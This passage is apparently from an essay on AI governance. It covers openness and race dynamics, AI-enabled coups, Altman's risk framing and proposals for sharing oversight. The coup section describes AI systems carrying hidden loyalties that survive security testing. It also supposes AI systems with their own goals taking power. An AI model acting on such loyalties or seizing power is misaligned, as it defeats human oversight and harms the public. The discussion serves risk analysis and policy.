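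The calculation uses the same *p* however few holders there are. This may be wrong, because the only holder of a very powerful model has more to gain from misusing it and faces fewer people able to resist. Central control is therefore safer only if the controllers are trustworthy and can prevent theft.

### Bostrom on openness and the race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered both dangers in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before most of today's open-weight models existed. He focused mainly on the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, which is broader than publishing weights. He asked how openness would affect the control problem of making AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem of getting the people AI empowers to use it for the common good.

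Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. This was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Bostrom quotes its co-founder Elon Musk, who said in 2015 that the best defence was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Who gains power from openness depends on which resource is scarce. If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence over AI would follow existing wealth and political power more closely. But if computing power is plentiful and progress depends on one last idea, openness could let a small group add that idea to everyone else's work and get ahead. Hardware is clearly a major constraint at present, given the cost of training a frontier model. Open weights may therefore give more power to other companies and governments than to ordinary people.

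Openness also makes the race closer, which worsens the control problem. Bostrom imagines a team that has finished a powerful AI but needs another six months to make it safe. If several rivals are close behind, the team may lose its lead by waiting. It would face a similar problem if the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, openness could raise or lower safety. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4. If openness only halves the lead, safety falls to 0.2. But Bostrom also expects teams to care less about losing if they trust the winner to share the benefits. If this also reduced enmity to 0.1, the leader could be completely safe. In this model, openness improves safety only when it reduces enmity by a larger proportion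 than it reduces the lead.

Bostrom points out that a policy of openness isn't a credible promise to share if the developer can reverse it. Meta's policy has this weakness because of its reservation about what it will open-source. Copies of its published models will remain available, but rivals can't count on receiving the next one.

He also doubts that many AIs would reliably keep one another in check. They might all share the same flaw, especially if openness leads developers to build on the same designs. This concern has become realistic because developers already build many of their models on open Chinese ones, although these come from several companies.

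Bostrom tentatively concluded that someone mainly concerned with existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent ruin, should probably see a closer race as harmful. Someone who gives priority to people alive today might disagree, because openness could bring AI's benefits sooner. Bostrom was more confident that developers should be open about safety methods, goals and governance, which lets outsiders help with safety and supervise a project without giving them the technology.

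The events of 2026 support part of this analysis, since the leaders had room to pause for weeks but not for years.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy if they controlled the most advanced AI systems. Until now anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the state running, and those people can refuse. AI systems that can do their jobs would remove this check.

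They describe three ways this might happen:

- A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots, for instance, might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- A few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use them to gain power until they could take over.

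Internal deployment carries the greatest risk of exclusive access, because outsiders may not know what the model can do. Gating reduces the risk if independent institutions are among the approved users, but a government that helps choose the users could exclude institutions that might oppose it. Open weights prevent exclusive access to the models developers publish, but not to stronger models they keep private. Published weights could also contain a secret loyalty that researchers examining them might miss.

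Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers adopt and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures do not require anyone to publish dangerous weights. For example, a developer could give a legislature, a court and a rival company hosted access to a model without letting criminals download it.

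Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument depends on whether AI could replace enough people and whether someone would use it this way. The argument explains convincingly why human cooperation protects a state, but it is weaker on enforcement. A company's leaders could rewrite or ignore a rule against misuse unless someone outside their control could stop them. An audit for secret loyalties would also require giving assessors more freedom than OpenAI currently does.

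A coup would also increase the danger of losing control of AI. A person who used AI systems to seize power would have to trust them with work that other people had previously supervised. If the systems had goals of their own, they would be in a good position to take power themselves.

### Altman's two dangers

Sam Altman warned in September that either losing control of AI or concentrated power could derail AI progress, and he welcomed a federal safety framework (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). In June 2025, he had suggested first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country.

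This order makes sense because distributing an AI that nobody can control would be reckless. But a few developers would have the strongest systems until they solved alignment, and Altman doesn't say who should decide when it has been solved. A company could, in good faith, keep finding reasons to wait while its own power grew.

OpenAI has done a great deal to let people use AI widely, but it has shared much less of the power to adapt, inspect or withdraw its strongest models. Its outside assessments are a small step towards sharing the power to inspect, though OpenAI still sets many of the limits on them. Altman's concern about concentrated power would be more convincing if he gave an outside body some irrevocable authority over OpenAI's strongest models.

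### Possible middle courses

Competition between hosts could limit each host's power. If many companies offer the same model, a customer who dislikes one host's price or privacy policy can move to another. But competing hosts don't by themselves solve misuse. If the weights are public, an abuser can run the model without any host. If the developer licenses the weights only to selected hosts, as Anthropic does with cloud companies, it can still withdraw the model from all of them. Competition between developers limits power further, because customers can choose between models as well as hosts. However, a government could order every company under its authority to cut off the same person.

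A publicly funded service could guarantee everyone some use of a strong model, much as a public library lends books. This would help people who can't afford a subscription and protect them from a company's commercial decisions. But it would mainly spread use of the model rather than control over it, and the government might monitor users or cut off its opponents. An independent operator, with legal limits on monitoring users and cutting them off, would reduce this danger. The service would also need a steady supply of strong models, which it would have to buy from the leading developers or train at great expense.

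A developer can share the powers to inspect and withdraw a model with outside overseers without publishing the model. Zuckerberg says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for its models and review whether each release meets them. This is better than leaving the decision to one person, but he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so the directors' independence depends partly on him. Government oversight would be harder for a company to ignore. However, his proposal to give the government early access to unfinished models could create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, unless courts and legislators could see how officials used the models.

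Buterin has suggested a way to divide the power to stop AI so that nobody can easily use it against a rival. He would start with liability rules that make those who develop or deploy AI pay for the harm it causes. If those rules weren't enough, he would support a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware, as Bitcoinist quotes him. Large AI computers would keep running only if three international bodies all approved every week. Their approval would apply to every machine or none, so no country could shut down another's computers and keep its own running. The aim is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

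Such a pause would also stop useful work, including the search for defences. Governments and chip makers would have to agree to build the system before the emergency, when they had least reason to accept its drawbacks. Because the system would exempt consumer hardware, people could still run any published model small enough for a home computer.
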